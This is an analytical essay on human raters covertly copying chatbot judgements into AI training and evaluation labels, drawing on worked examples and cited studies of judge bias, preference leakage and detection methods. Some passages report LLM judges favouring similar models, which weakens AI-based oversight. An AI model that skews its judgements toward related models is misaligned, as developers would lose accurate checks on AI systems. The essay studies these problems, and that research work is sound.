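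Suppose the AI accepts 62% of all answers. On the audit sample, it accepts 60% and human auditors accept 53%, so its rate is 7 points too high and the corrected estimate is 62 − 7 = 55%. Suppose instead that the auditors copied 40% of their labels from the same AI. Their acceptance rate would become 0.6 × 53 + 0.4 × 60 = 55.8%, the correction would shrink to 4.2 points, and the estimate would rise to 57.8%. If they had copied every label, the correction would be zero and the estimate would stay at 62%.

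The margin of error shrinks as well. The 95% interval is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(σ²₍f−Y₎/*n* + σ²₍f₎/*N*),

where σ²₍f−Y₎ is the variance of the difference between the AI's rating and the person's, and σ²₍f₎ is the variance of the AI's ratings. Copying makes those differences rarer. With 1,000 audit labels, 100,000 other answers, and an AI that disagrees with honest auditors on 19% of items, the honest result is 55.0 ± 2.7 points. The contaminated one is 57.8 ± 2.1, an interval that no longer includes 55.

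*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that poor AI predictions don't make a prediction-powered estimate invalid, though they fail to make it more precise. But the estimate's validity depends entirely on the small labelled set. Someone must have observed the true outcomes there, and the predictions must be independent of that data. A label that a rater copied from an AI violates both conditions.

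### Do developers need independent ratings?

Many developers openly train on AI labels. Machines labeled most of the 26 million pairs in the final Skywork training set, and Liu and colleagues were satisfied with the result. If it mattered so much that labels be independent of models, training on AI labels should have failed.

That is a good objection for training, because a reward model can be fitted to any labels that are right often enough, whoever produced them. But it doesn't apply to the examples above, where the company collects human labels to find out where an AI is wrong. Liu and colleagues kept a human-verified gold set for a similar reason, even though machines did most of their labelling.

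Human raters are not fully independent of each other either. In the Google DeepMind fact-checking study, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the majority vote 80.6%. If the raters' errors had been independent and equally likely on every sentence, a majority vote of three raters would have been right about 84% of the time. Some sentences are hard for everyone, and many people share the same misconceptions. Raters may also make the same mistakes as a model, as Shi and colleagues suspected theirs did. Covert copying therefore reduces independence that was already partial, by an amount that depends on what raters do with the chatbot.

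### Using a chatbot without depending on it

A rater who uses a chatbot only to tidy up her explanation, like the Korean rater in the earlier example, has still chosen the score herself. Xu and Malkin counted any open-ended answer written with an LLM's help as LLM use, because researchers can't tell whether an LLM corrected a sentence or made it up. Estimates like this can therefore be much higher than *c*, the share of scores that a chatbot decided.

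The damage is small when *c* is small. If raters copied 5% of labels, the judge in the second illustration would appear to agree with people 71.5% of the time instead of 70%, and a difference of 1.5 percentage points would change few decisions.

Even if only 5% of all labels are copied from a chatbot, the share can be much higher on certain items. Raters gain most from a chatbot when the replies are long or the subject is unfamiliar. If all the copied labels fall on the hardest tenth of the items, half the labels in that tenth are copies. Those are also the items on which a developer is least sure of the AI and most wants a human opinion.

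Raters may also use different chatbots, but the evidence suggests that the chatbots' mistakes would not cancel out in a large dataset the way careless people's mistakes do, because different models often make the same ones. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from random choice among the three wrong options. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and usually ten options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%.

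Models shared more errors when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were similar in size. After Kim and colleagues controlled for these factors, more accurate models still shared more errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though there is no publicly known connection between them.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests whether voting among models corrects their errors. On questions about the Colombian legal system, the models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, even though at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Some of the wrong options were attractive, so people might well have chosen them too. Still, when five raters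 agree, a company that doesn't know whether they used chatbots may in effect be counting one opinion five times.

Measuring how alike two models are takes some care, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, correct for this with a measure they call CAPA:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

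Chance agreement is how often two models of the same accuracy would agree if their errors were unrelated. Suppose two models each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would both be right on 64% and make the same mistake on another 1.3%, which gives a chance agreement of about 65%. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is about 0.42, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means they always agree.

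Goel and colleagues then had nine models judge other models' answers. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them, even after controlling for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. But on a multiple-choice version with an answer key, the small Qwen model got 41% right and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues found that judges overestimate models less accurate than themselves, because a judge marks a wrong answer as right when it would have given the same answer.

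Covert assistance can inflate measured agreement even if the rater copies from a model other than the one under evaluation. In the second illustration, suppose she copies from a related model that agrees with the judge on 90% of items. Measured agreement is then 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.76, still 6 points too high.

### Preference leakage

The copied labels discussed so far distorted only measurements. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a model's preferences enter training data and a related model later evaluates the model trained on it. They had three LLMs (GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3) each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three LLMs then compared the students in pairs.

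The leakage score compares a student model's win rate under the judge that taught it with its average win rate under both judges. Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student in 60% of comparisons and Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in 40%. The average is 50%, so GPT-4o's bias towards its own student is (60 − 50) / 50 = 20%. If Gemini favours its own student by the same amount, the leakage score for the pair is also 20%.

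With Mistral-7B as the student, the leakage score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and practically zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so leakage isn't inevitable. Leakage also occurred when the judge was a different model from the teacher. The score for GPT-4o's and Gemini's students was 8.9% when the judges were GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which belong to the same series as the teachers, and 2.8% when the judges came from older series by the same companies.

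These students learned to imitate whole answers, whereas a rater who copies a chatbot passes on only its preferences. Li, Sun and colleagues also tested something closer to that. They had GPT-4o and Gemini choose between pairs of existing replies, then trained students on those choices with direct preference optimisation. The leakage score fell to 5.2%. This modest effect is the better guide to what copied ratings might do, though it comes from one pair of judges and one small student model. Every preference label also came from an LLM, so a dataset with some honest ratings might show a smaller effect.

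In the experiments with whole answers, leakage increased with the share of machine-written data and didn't vanish below any threshold. It was worst on subjective questions. The judges were also bad at recognising their own students' answers, so asking them about conflicts of interest wouldn't help. Removing the students' style or formatting from the answers reduced the leakage where it had been large.

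A developer who knows that GPT-4o supplied some training labels can pick a judge model from another model family. If raters submitted GPT-4o's opinions as their own, the developer would not know to avoid a judge from GPT-4o's family. Li, Sun and colleagues tried five corrections, and the best cut the bias on their measure from 17.8 to 7.3, but calculating either number required human-labelled comparisons.

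### Signs of copying in the scores

The formula for measured agreement shows why a single percentage isn't enough to work out how many labels are copies. A full dataset contains much more information, and two studies have tried to use it.

In *Who's Your Judge?*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to tell groups of four human judgements from groups of four LLM judgements. When each judgement consisted of several scores, such as one for helpfulness and one for correctness, a classifier given only the scores ranked the LLM's group as more likely to be an LLM's over 99% of the time. LLMs evidently combine scores in ways that people don't. On the comparisons from NVIDIA's HelpSteer3, where each judgement is one number, the same classifier's success rate was only 64.5%, where chance is 50%. Giving it the text of the replies didn't help.

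Their own detector, J-Detector, also looks at qualities that LLM judges tend to favour in replies, such as length, fluency and a confident tone, and they report that this works better. But they generated the machine judgements by running the LLMs themselves, so they tested the detector only on LLM scores that nobody had altered. A rater who follows a chatbot on some items and overrules it on others will be harder to spot.

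The best argument that ratings can reveal copying comes from Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*. They build on peer prediction, a family of methods that score a rater by how well her answers predict other people's, without needing an answer key. Copying can defeat the simple versions, because two raters who copy the same chatbot predict each other very well. Zhang and colleagues therefore have the company label the questions with its own chatbot and give raters credit only for agreement that the chatbot's labels don't explain.

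The company groups the questions by the label its chatbot gave. Within each group, it measures how often a rater's answer matches a colleague's answer to the same question, and how often it matches the colleague's answer to a different question in the group. The rater's score is the first rate minus the second.

In another invented example, the company's chatbot has labelled 100 online comments "not toxic", but two attentive raters both think the same ten are toxic. They agree on all 100 comments, whereas their answers to randomly paired different comments would match 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Each rater's score is the difference, 0.18. A third rater copies a chatbot that shares the opinions of the company's, so she marks all 100 "not toxic". She agrees with an attentive colleague on 90% of the comments, which would look respectable in a normal quality check. But their answers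 to randomly paired comments also match 90% of the time, so her score is zero.

Whether this works depends on how raters use their chatbots. Zhang and colleagues first consider raters who answer some questions honestly and, on the rest, guess or copy without looking. For them, the method needs the following condition:

*I*(Xᵢ; Xⱼ | Z) > max[*I*(Zᵢ; Zⱼ | Z), *I*(Zᵢ; Xⱼ | Z)].

Xᵢ and Xⱼ are the honest judgements of two raters, Zᵢ and Zⱼ are the chatbot labels they could copy instead, and Z is the company's own chatbot label. *I* measures how strongly two sets of answers are related once Z is known. In words, once the company's chatbot label is known, two raters' honest judgements must be more strongly related to each other than two copied labels are, or than a copied label is to an honest judgement.

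To guard against every possible way of using a chatbot, the method needs to meet two much stricter conditions. Once the company knows its own chatbot's label, it must learn almost nothing more from a rater's chatbot label about the correct answer, or about the labels other raters' chatbots give.

Zhang and colleagues tested the conditions with labels from five LLMs on two kinds of data. Crowdworkers had marked 3,459 social media comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, and two ordinary raters and two experts had compared each of 10,461 pairs of LLM answers. The strict conditions generally failed, but the milder one generally held if the company used the same model as the cheaters. In the preference data, GPT-4's labels were at first more strongly related to human labels than two experts' labels were to each other. After the researchers accounted for a second set of GPT-4 labels, the relationship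 between the experts' labels was the stronger of the two.

They then replaced some of the real raters with simulated cheaters. Some always gave an LLM's label, some clicked at random, and some nearly always gave the most common label. Each group made up between 0 and 20% of raters. The table shows how often each method scored a real rater above a cheater when the LLM was GPT-4. Random guessing would score 0.50.

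| Task | Agreement with other raters | Peer prediction without LLM labels | Reliability estimated from all ratings | Peer prediction with LLM labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hatefulness | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| Offensiveness | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxicity | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preference between two answers | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

The new method makes little difference on the first three tasks but a large one on preferences, the task closest to a rater's usual work. It is also more dependable there. In the worst tenth of the simulated crowds, it scored 0.77 or less, while the older methods scored 0.45 or less and so ranked cheaters above honest raters. The older methods did well when there were few LLM cheaters, since a lone copier stands out. The company doesn't need to label every question with its own chatbot, because labeling half was usually enough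 to beat peer prediction without LLM labels. If it doesn't know which LLM the cheaters use, it can calculate scores with several and take each rater's lowest.

This is a real advance on a task where text detectors have no text to examine. The method adds chatbot labels from outside, so it doesn't quite refute the premise that the share of copied labels can't be determined from the *ratings alone*. It also ranks raters without estimating how many are cheating, and some real raters scored below the average cheater, though Zhang and colleagues note that a few of those may have been cheaters already. Raters averaged about 73 questions each in one dataset and 180 in another, so the method probably needs a fairly long work history.

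A more serious weakness is how Zhang and colleagues treat mixed judgements, in which a rater forms her own opinion and then blends it with a chatbot's. They call this complex and impractical, and say that it often resembles malice more than laziness. But a conscientious rater does this when she asks a chatbot to check her score and then changes it. Such blending falls under the strict conditions, which failed, and Zhang and colleagues concede that detecting it may take a substantial number of verified answers. So a company can hope to find raters who copy a chatbot's answers outright, but the share of scores that a chatbot has influenced remains unknown.

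They also assume that human judgement is the standard to aim for. If LLMs become much better than people at a task, any agreement among people that the LLM's answer doesn't explain may come from a shared mistake, and the method would reward them for making it.

### What training does with a consistent error

Suppose 70% of unassisted raters would prefer reply A to reply B, and A really is better. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70% preference means the two reward scores differ by 0.85. If 40% of raters stop reading and click at random, the preference for A falls to 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 62%, and the difference falls to 0.49. The reward model learns more slowly, but it still learns that A is better. If the same 40% instead copy a chatbot that always picks B, only 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of labels favour A. The difference becomes −0.32, and the reward model learns that B is better. Collecting ten times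 as many labels would help with the random clicking, but with the copied labels it would only make the wrong estimate more precise.

In this example, A loses its lead once more than about 29% of raters copy. A much smaller share is enough to reverse the order when unassisted raters are nearly evenly split.

Reinforcement learning would then spread the copied error, as in the earlier example of a critic that flags missing error handling whether or not it matters. This claim is based more on reasoning than on experiment, since McAleese and colleagues raised the risk but did not test it. The nearest evidence, the experiment in which students learned from an LLM's preferences, found a small bias.

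Human raters, like chatbots, can make consistent errors as well as random ones. A chatbot could remove a consistent human error by catching a kind of bug that unassisted raters all overlook. But developers often use LLMs to check the trained assistant, and because LLMs tend to make the same mistakes, the check is more likely to miss errors that came from an LLM than errors that came only from people.

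### When the chatbot is the better rater

One objection is that copying may improve the data. In OpenAI's experiment, LLM critics caught more planted bugs than experienced contractors did. In the fact-checking study, individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and the AI was right 87.7% of the time. If the raters had secretly copied 40% of their answers from the AI, the accuracy of individual ratings would have risen to 0.6 × 75.1 + 0.4 × 87.7 = 80.1%. A reward model trained on these labels might well be better than one trained on unassisted ratings.

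The objection mostly holds for training on questions with right answers. But the company can't tell that raters had AI help, and it can't rely on that help. A rater's private chatbot may be far worse than a purpose-built fact-checker with a search engine, and it may change overnight when its provider updates it. If the company had wanted AI labels, it could have chosen the model, measured its accuracy and saved the raters' wages.

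High average accuracy also doesn't guarantee correct conclusions. Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, had 18 LLMs repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies and used the resulting 13 million labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain are more right-wing on economics than Labour ones. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions differed from those that the human labels supported. More accurate models did better, but accuracy explained only a small part of the risk. If a model mislabels one party's manifestos more often than the other's, it can create or hide a difference while labelling most sentences correctly. A company that compares two assistants can likewise reach the wrong conclusion if a chatbot's errors favour one of them.

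In tests by Baumann and colleagues, analyses using 100 human labels and no LLM labels found differences that weren't there in about 10% of cases. Analyses that combined human and LLM labels without correcting for the LLM's errors did so in 30 to 40% of cases. A dataset with covert assistance is an uncorrected mixture of this kind, because researchers can't correct for LLM labels they don't know about. The comparison favours human labels, because they also served as the correct answers. Small human samples can miss real differences too. Counting those misses, about 20% of conclusions were wrong even with 1,000 human labels.

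An accurate chatbot can still lower accuracy if raters use it on the wrong items. Routing worked in the fact-checking study because people judged only the sentences on which the AI had low confidence, and their majority vote was more accurate than the AI on those sentences. Raters who secretly use a chatbot see no such confidence score and turn to the chatbot when they find a sentence difficult. If the AI is often less reliable on those sentences too, raters will replace their own judgement with the AI's where theirs was better.

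## When a rating must be the rater's own judgement

Whether code contains a bug doesn't depend on who finds it. When CriticGPT flagged that a file in /safedir-old would pass a check meant for /safedir, a rater could confirm this herself, and the AI's help made her score no worse. But she can't look up the answer to a question such as "Does this joke offend you?", because the answer is her own reaction. If she submits a chatbot's opinion instead, the rating is wrong even if the opinion is sensible and most people share it.

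Many rating tasks mix the two kinds of question. A rater may call one reply more "helpful" because it is friendlier, because the other contains a mistake, or for both reasons. How much a chatbot may contribute therefore depends on why the company wanted a human rating.

### Three reasons to ask a person

Coyne distinguishes three roles for raters. The paper doesn't discuss raters who use AI, but each role implies a different limit on AI use.

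In the extension model, raters apply the designers' beliefs or preferences to cases that the designers have no time to judge. A rater should answer as she thinks they would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree. One of Coyne's examples is InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model whose designers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences. The designers tested how often applicants agreed with them, and they answered raters' questions about borderline cases in a chat room. AI help may change anything about such a rating, including the score, if it brings the score closer to the one the designers would have given. A chatbot that has their guidelines and worked examples might do this well. A rater's private chatbot may have neither, and would then apply preferences that another company trained into it. The designers can test either kind of help by rating some of the items themselves.

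In the evidence model, a rating gives designers evidence about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct, or about a community's views, such as whether people find an expression offensive. For facts, raters may let AI help change their scores if it makes the scores more accurate, provided that nobody counts five copies of one chatbot's verdict as five independent judgements.

When ratings are meant to capture a community's views, the help a rater may use depends on whether she is estimating those views or belongs to a representative sample of the community. If she is estimating whether most people would find a joke offensive, a chatbot could improve her answer by finding a relevant opinion poll. A rater in a representative sample answers for herself, though a chatbot may still translate the joke or explain a reference in it. But if the chatbot's opinion changes how offensive she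 says the joke is, it has the same effect as a leading question in a poll.

Suppose 30 out of 100 raters would call a joke offensive, but half of those 30 consult a chatbot and accept its answer that the joke is harmless. Now only 15 call it offensive. The majority verdict is "not offensive" both times, so a company that records only majorities would miss the change. Coyne argues that for questions like this, designers should record the share of raters who give each answer, because they want to know how views are spread. A standard quality check would even show an improvement, because the chance that two randomly chosen raters agree has risen from 58% to 74%. Coyne advises against using agreement to validate ratings of this kind.

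In the authority model, a rating counts because of who gave it. Designers have a reason to act on it without first deciding that it is correct, much as people accept the result of a vote they lost. Coyne thinks a lone rater lacks this authority, but a group can have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers agree to let them decide. Coyne compares such a group to a small legislature and recommends the model for political controversies, such as whether an assistant should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer.

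A legislator may read briefings and take advice, and her vote is still her own. Similarly, a rater on such a panel may learn from AI and even change her mind as a result. But the AI must not vote for her, even if it could predict her vote perfectly, because a prediction has no authority to settle a dispute. If most of the panel consults the same chatbot, which nobody selected as an adviser, it also influences most of the votes and weakens the panel's claim to represent the population.

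### Which reply is kinder?

Suppose a user writes that her father died last week and that she can't sleep. Reply A offers condolences and asks what he was like. Reply B explains the stages of grief, lists four ways to sleep better and recommends a counsellor. The rater leans towards A but isn't sure, so she asks a chatbot which reply is kinder. The chatbot picks B because it explains what the user is going through and offers practical support, and the rater submits B.

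If her job was to extend the designers' judgement, whether the change is good depends on what they want. Perhaps their guidelines ask for practical help and she had forgotten this, or perhaps they have read too many lists and want the assistant to let people talk. Coyne would usually leave tone to the designers, since it is their product. They can read the two replies, decide, and correct the label if necessary.

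If the rater was supplying evidence, it matters what the evidence was about. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) collected ratings of 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with trained experts quite well, with a median kappa of 0.60 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less, with a median reported as 0.33 in one place and 0.20 in another. By the experts' standards, then, the rater's judgements would probably improve if she listened to the chatbot.

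But in one of the datasets, the people who had asked for support also rated the replies. On six of its nine measures, the crowdworkers agreed with them more closely than the experts did, with a median kappa of 0.33 compared with 0.11. Kumar and colleagues warn that this may only mean that crowdworkers and people seeking support both give generous scores. If the agreement reflects more than generosity, a chatbot that judges like an expert could lead the rater away from what a grieving person would find kind.

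She would have authority only if the company had put her on a representative panel to decide how an assistant should treat bereaved people, for instance whether it should comfort them itself or encourage them to turn to friends. She could then ask a chatbot what grief counsellors recommend, and the answer might persuade her. But if she let the chatbot choose, the panel would record her vote without getting her judgement.

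### An experiment with suggested labels

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested how suggestions affect a task that calls for interpretation. They preregistered their hypotheses and hired 410 crowdworkers, who made over 7,000 annotations. The main material was 200 excerpts from community conversations in New York about Covid-19 and vaccination. For each excerpt, workers ticked whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Family & Friends" as an influence on someone's health decisions. Five people labelled each excerpt, and a label counted if at least three chose it.

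One group worked without help. The others saw GPT-4's suggested labels as a line of text, as the same line with a notice that it came from an AI, or as highlighted options on the form. The researchers repeated the plain-text version with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, and again with GPT-4 on 200 excerpts from conversations in Boston.

| New York excerpts | No help | GPT-4's suggestions |
|---|---|---|
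| Average time per excerpt | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| GPT-4's labels that at least three of five people chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| GPT-4's labels that all five people chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 (plain text) |

Assisted workers took longer, possibly because they also had to say how helpful the suggestions were. They reported more confidence in their answers and a better understanding of the community's concerns, with small to medium effects. Workers in all groups failed about 12% of the test questions, with no significant difference between groups. Schroeder and colleagues had picked these questions because nearly everyone agreed on the answers. The results show that assisted workers were paying attention, but not whose judgement they relied on when an excerpt was open to interpretation.

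The F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of the right labels that it finds. GPT-4's score rose by 0.32 only because the human labels used as the correct answers had changed, as its own labels were the same in both comparisons. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the researchers compared its labels with those of people who had seen Llama's labels. On one label, about trust in community organisations, GPT-4's score rose from 0.28 to 0.82.

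The suggestions would also have changed what a social scientist concluded from the conversations. Without help, the majority found 4 excerpts in which the speaker based a health decision on data, compared with 19 when GPT-4's suggestions were shown as text.

The experimenters had full records of this assistance, including who had seen which suggestions. Workers who knew that the suggestions came from an AI accepted about as many as the others did. Permission and records did not keep the labels independent. They helped the experimenters measure the change, but only because a control group had worked without help.

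The experiment can't show whether 4 or 19 is closer to the truth. People who have to keep 20 labels in mind will miss some, and the suggestions may have reminded them. If the crowdworkers' job was to extend the judgement of the community workers who wrote the labels, those community workers could say which count was better. If their job was to give their own readings, there is no correct answer to check against, and losing the variety in those readings is itself a harm.

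Suggestions may have less influence in other settings. *More Than Sum of Its Parts* (2026), a study of hate speech that combines text and images, normally gave its raters hints from a model. It reports that when the same raters labelled 500 new items without hints, their agreement hardly changed (a kappa of 0.57, compared with 0.59 with hints), and concludes that the hints had a negligible effect. This is mildly reassuring, since raters who follow the same hints usually agree more. But agreement can stay the same while the answers change, and these raters may already have absorbed the model's standards from earlier items.

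### Do raters have opinions to protect?

Protecting a rater's own judgement makes sense only if the rater has one. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues doubt that raters always do in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). Researchers have found since the 1960s that people answer survey questions on which they have no opinion, and that they often form opinions while answering, based on whatever the wording brings to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that raters often have stable views about clear differences in quality, but they worry more about value judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral.

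Researchers looked for people who had rated very similar items in two public datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, and counted scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale as inconsistent. By that measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. One PRISM rater gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a request is, one rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded request for much the same thing. The 36% is somewhat misleading because it comes from only seven pairs of prompts, four of which differed in meaning. On the three pairs that meant the same, 29% of the ratings were more than 15 points apart.

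Raters may not recognise their own choices. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose between AI replies and then explained each choice. Four times per person, the explanation page showed the rejected reply as the chosen one. They missed the swap 91% of the time, and some went on to praise the rejected reply. A written justification therefore proves little about a score. The original choices weren't necessarily arbitrary, since people may just forget which of two unfamiliar texts they preferred, and some explanations still fitted the reply they had actually chosen.

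If a person's score for a greeting means nothing, it is hard to see what a chatbot could spoil. Averaging over many raters, the usual answer to this objection, removes only some of the noise in human scores. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent half, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale may explain part of this, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Human raters may also share biases for other reasons. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes the untested hypothesis that raters under psychological strain prefer replies that acknowledge the user's feelings at once and stay with them before moving on. In the example of the grieving user, such a bias would favour reply A.

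People and chatbots fail in different ways, and human failures are easier to discover. A rater who has no opinion will probably give a different score when asked again, which is how Ghafouri and colleagues found the problem. If she asks a chatbot both times, she may well submit the same score twice. The score would then pass a consistency test as a genuine preference, although no person holds it.

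Raters who use the same chatbot are also more likely to err in the same direction. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes how human and LLM judgements of creative writing can each fail. Where people agreed little more than they would by chance, the majority verdict depended on who was in the sample. LLM judges, by contrast, strongly preferred text from models that reason before they write.

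The order in which a rater pastes two replies into a chatbot can also affect its answer. *Direct Advantage Regression* (2025) reports that LLMs agreed with the human preference 63% of the time when the reply that people preferred came first and 69% when it came second. If all raters see the replies in the same order and copy them into a chatbot that way, their ratings can share this bias. The company can turn it into noise by shuffling the order for each rater.

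Chatbots also seem to be worse guides to human opinion where opinions differ. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, had 25 people judge each answer to a set of open-ended requests. LLM judges and reward models matched the human ratings less well when answers were of similar quality and people disagreed about them. These close comparisons may matter most for training. When Wu reversed 30% of the labels in a training set, reward models lost almost all of what they had learned if the reversed labels were on close pairs, but kept most of it if they were on clear ones. Raters are probably most tempted to ask a chatbot about close pairs, but copying its answers should do less damage than in Wu's test because not every answer would reverse the label.

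When a rater has no opinion, it is most accurate to record that she has none. Ghafouri and colleagues note that survey answers change dramatically when people can choose "I don't know". On NVIDIA's scale, a rater who sees no difference between two valid replies must still give a preference, and she can easily get one from a chatbot.

### Informing a rater or deciding for her

For ratings of this kind, a rater can be given information, such as a translation of the user's message. Telling her "B is kinder" is unacceptable because it makes the judgement for her. It is less clear whether giving her arguments is acceptable.

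In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how plausible various answers to everyday questions were. One question was where someone without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the accepted answer was "bedroom". GPT-4o had written one argument for and one against each answer. The arguments contained no new evidence. The one for "bedroom" was that a bedroom is private, and the one against was that many people share theirs.

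Arguments against accepted answers lowered their average rating by 1.4 points on one set of questions and 1.1 on another. Arguments for wrong answers raised their ratings by almost half a point. Arguments for accepted answers lowered their ratings slightly, perhaps because it seems suspicious to argue for something obvious. When people saw both arguments, they still rated accepted answers about 0.7 points lower than with no argument. In the earlier experiment with ChatGPT's explanations, showing both sides had removed most of the over-reliance on wrong verdicts, but a judgement of degree can shift even if neither side is more convincing. The ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so differences between the participants may explain some of these changes.

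Comparing the two arguments with each other avoids that problem. On the first set of questions, accepted answers averaged 3.84 when people saw the argument for them and 2.72 when they saw the argument against, so the side the model took made a difference of more than a point. This suggests a practical test. The more a rating depends on which side the helper takes, the more the helper is making the judgement for the rater. A good translation shouldn't have this effect, because two competent translators who disagree about whether a joke is offensive should still give the rater the same joke.

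By this test, help can change a rating a lot and still only inform the rater. A rater who learns that a harmless-looking word is a slur may move her rating from one end of the scale to the other, but she would have moved it just as far whichever side her informant was on.

Ratings made without AI are still influenced by how they are collected. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) concludes that human feedback reflects the interface as well as people's preferences, and cites research in which people overrode their own judgement because they wanted to teach a system better norms. Designers influence every rating through the wording of the question and the layout of the page. They know what wording they used and can compare it with alternatives, but they can't do the same with a rater's chatbot conversation if they never see it.

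The timing of help can also keep the rater's judgement separate from the AI's. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labels the attributes of speakers in several languages, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own initial judgement. If a pipeline stores both answers, designers can measure how much raters changed their answers and choose which one to use. The later answer is probably better when raters are looking for a bug in code, but designers should keep the first when raters are judging whether something is offensive.

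A rater with a private chatbot could also decide before asking it, but the pipeline receives only one answer, with no record of whether she chose it before or after consulting the chatbot. She may also find it hard to get information from the chatbot without its verdict. If she pastes in both replies to the grieving user and asks only what the "stages of grief" are, the chatbot may add that B is the kinder reply.

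## Prohibiting, detecting or supplying AI assistance

A company can't see what raters type into their own chatbots. It can forbid chatbots, make them awkward to use, look for signs of their use, pay raters in a way that rewards care, or give raters an assistant whose use it can log. These measures differ in how much they reduce hidden use and in how much the company knows about the use that remains, and a measure can do well in one respect but badly in the other.

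### Requests and hurdles

In the EPFL prevention experiment, Veselovsky and colleagues asked 720 Prolific workers to summarise a medical abstract, randomly dividing them into nine groups of about 80. A third got ordinary instructions. Another third read that the researchers wanted the best human responses possible, in the worker's own words. The rest read that they must not use ChatGPT or other AI models, and that the researchers would monitor this. Each third contained a group that could copy and paste freely, a group that saw the abstract as an image and so couldn't copy its text, and a group whose web page blocked copying and pasting.

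| Estimated LLM use | No hurdle | Abstract as image | Copy and paste blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| No request | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect request | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

The estimates come from the team's text classifier and have margins of error of about four to seven percentage points. A direct request combined with either hurdle reduced estimated use to about 16%. The direct request alone and the block on copying alone each left it at about 24%. Across all groups, the indirect request lowered it by about two points, a difference that could be due to chance.

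The true reduction could be larger, because some of the remaining 16% may be false alarms. The classifier had earlier flagged 9% of summaries with no pasted text. The reduction could also be smaller if the request made some workers rewrite the chatbot's text more thoroughly, since the classifier would have missed those summaries. The direct request also included a threat of monitoring, so the experiment can't show whether a polite request would have worked as well.

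Afterwards, a form asked workers whether they had used AI. It promised that they would be paid and that their accounts would not be penalized, even if the instructions had mentioned monitoring. Of the 31 workers flagged by the strictest checks, only 11 admitted using AI. A few of the other 20 may have been telling the truth, because one check assumed a typing speed of 80 words a minute, and someone could have exceeded that speed without a chatbot by pasting sentences from the abstract. The others may not have believed the promise because it came right after a threat.

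Among summaries that the classifier judged to be human, those written after a direct request scored 6.2% lower on the keyword measure of quality. Veselovsky and colleagues conclude that preventing LLM use may conflict with getting good answers. But the request may not have made anyone write worse. Without it, the workers least willing to write a summary could use a chatbot, and the classifier would remove many of their texts from the human group. After the request, some of these workers wrote their own summaries, which may have lowered the average. In that case, the lower score more accurately reflects what these workers produce unaided.

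### What blocking copy and paste hides

Blocking copy and paste looks far more effective when measured by the strict checks than by the classifier. Among workers who received no request, the block reduced the share with strong evidence of LLM use from 10.9% to 1.2%, and the share who admitted using an LLM from 15.8% to 4.9%. The classifier's estimate fell only from 27.6% to 24.1%. One of the strict checks looked for blank lines that ChatGPT's web page adds to copied text, which can't appear in a form that doesn't allow pasting. A company that counted only such traces would think it had almost ended chatbot use, even though the block might mostly have removed the evidence.

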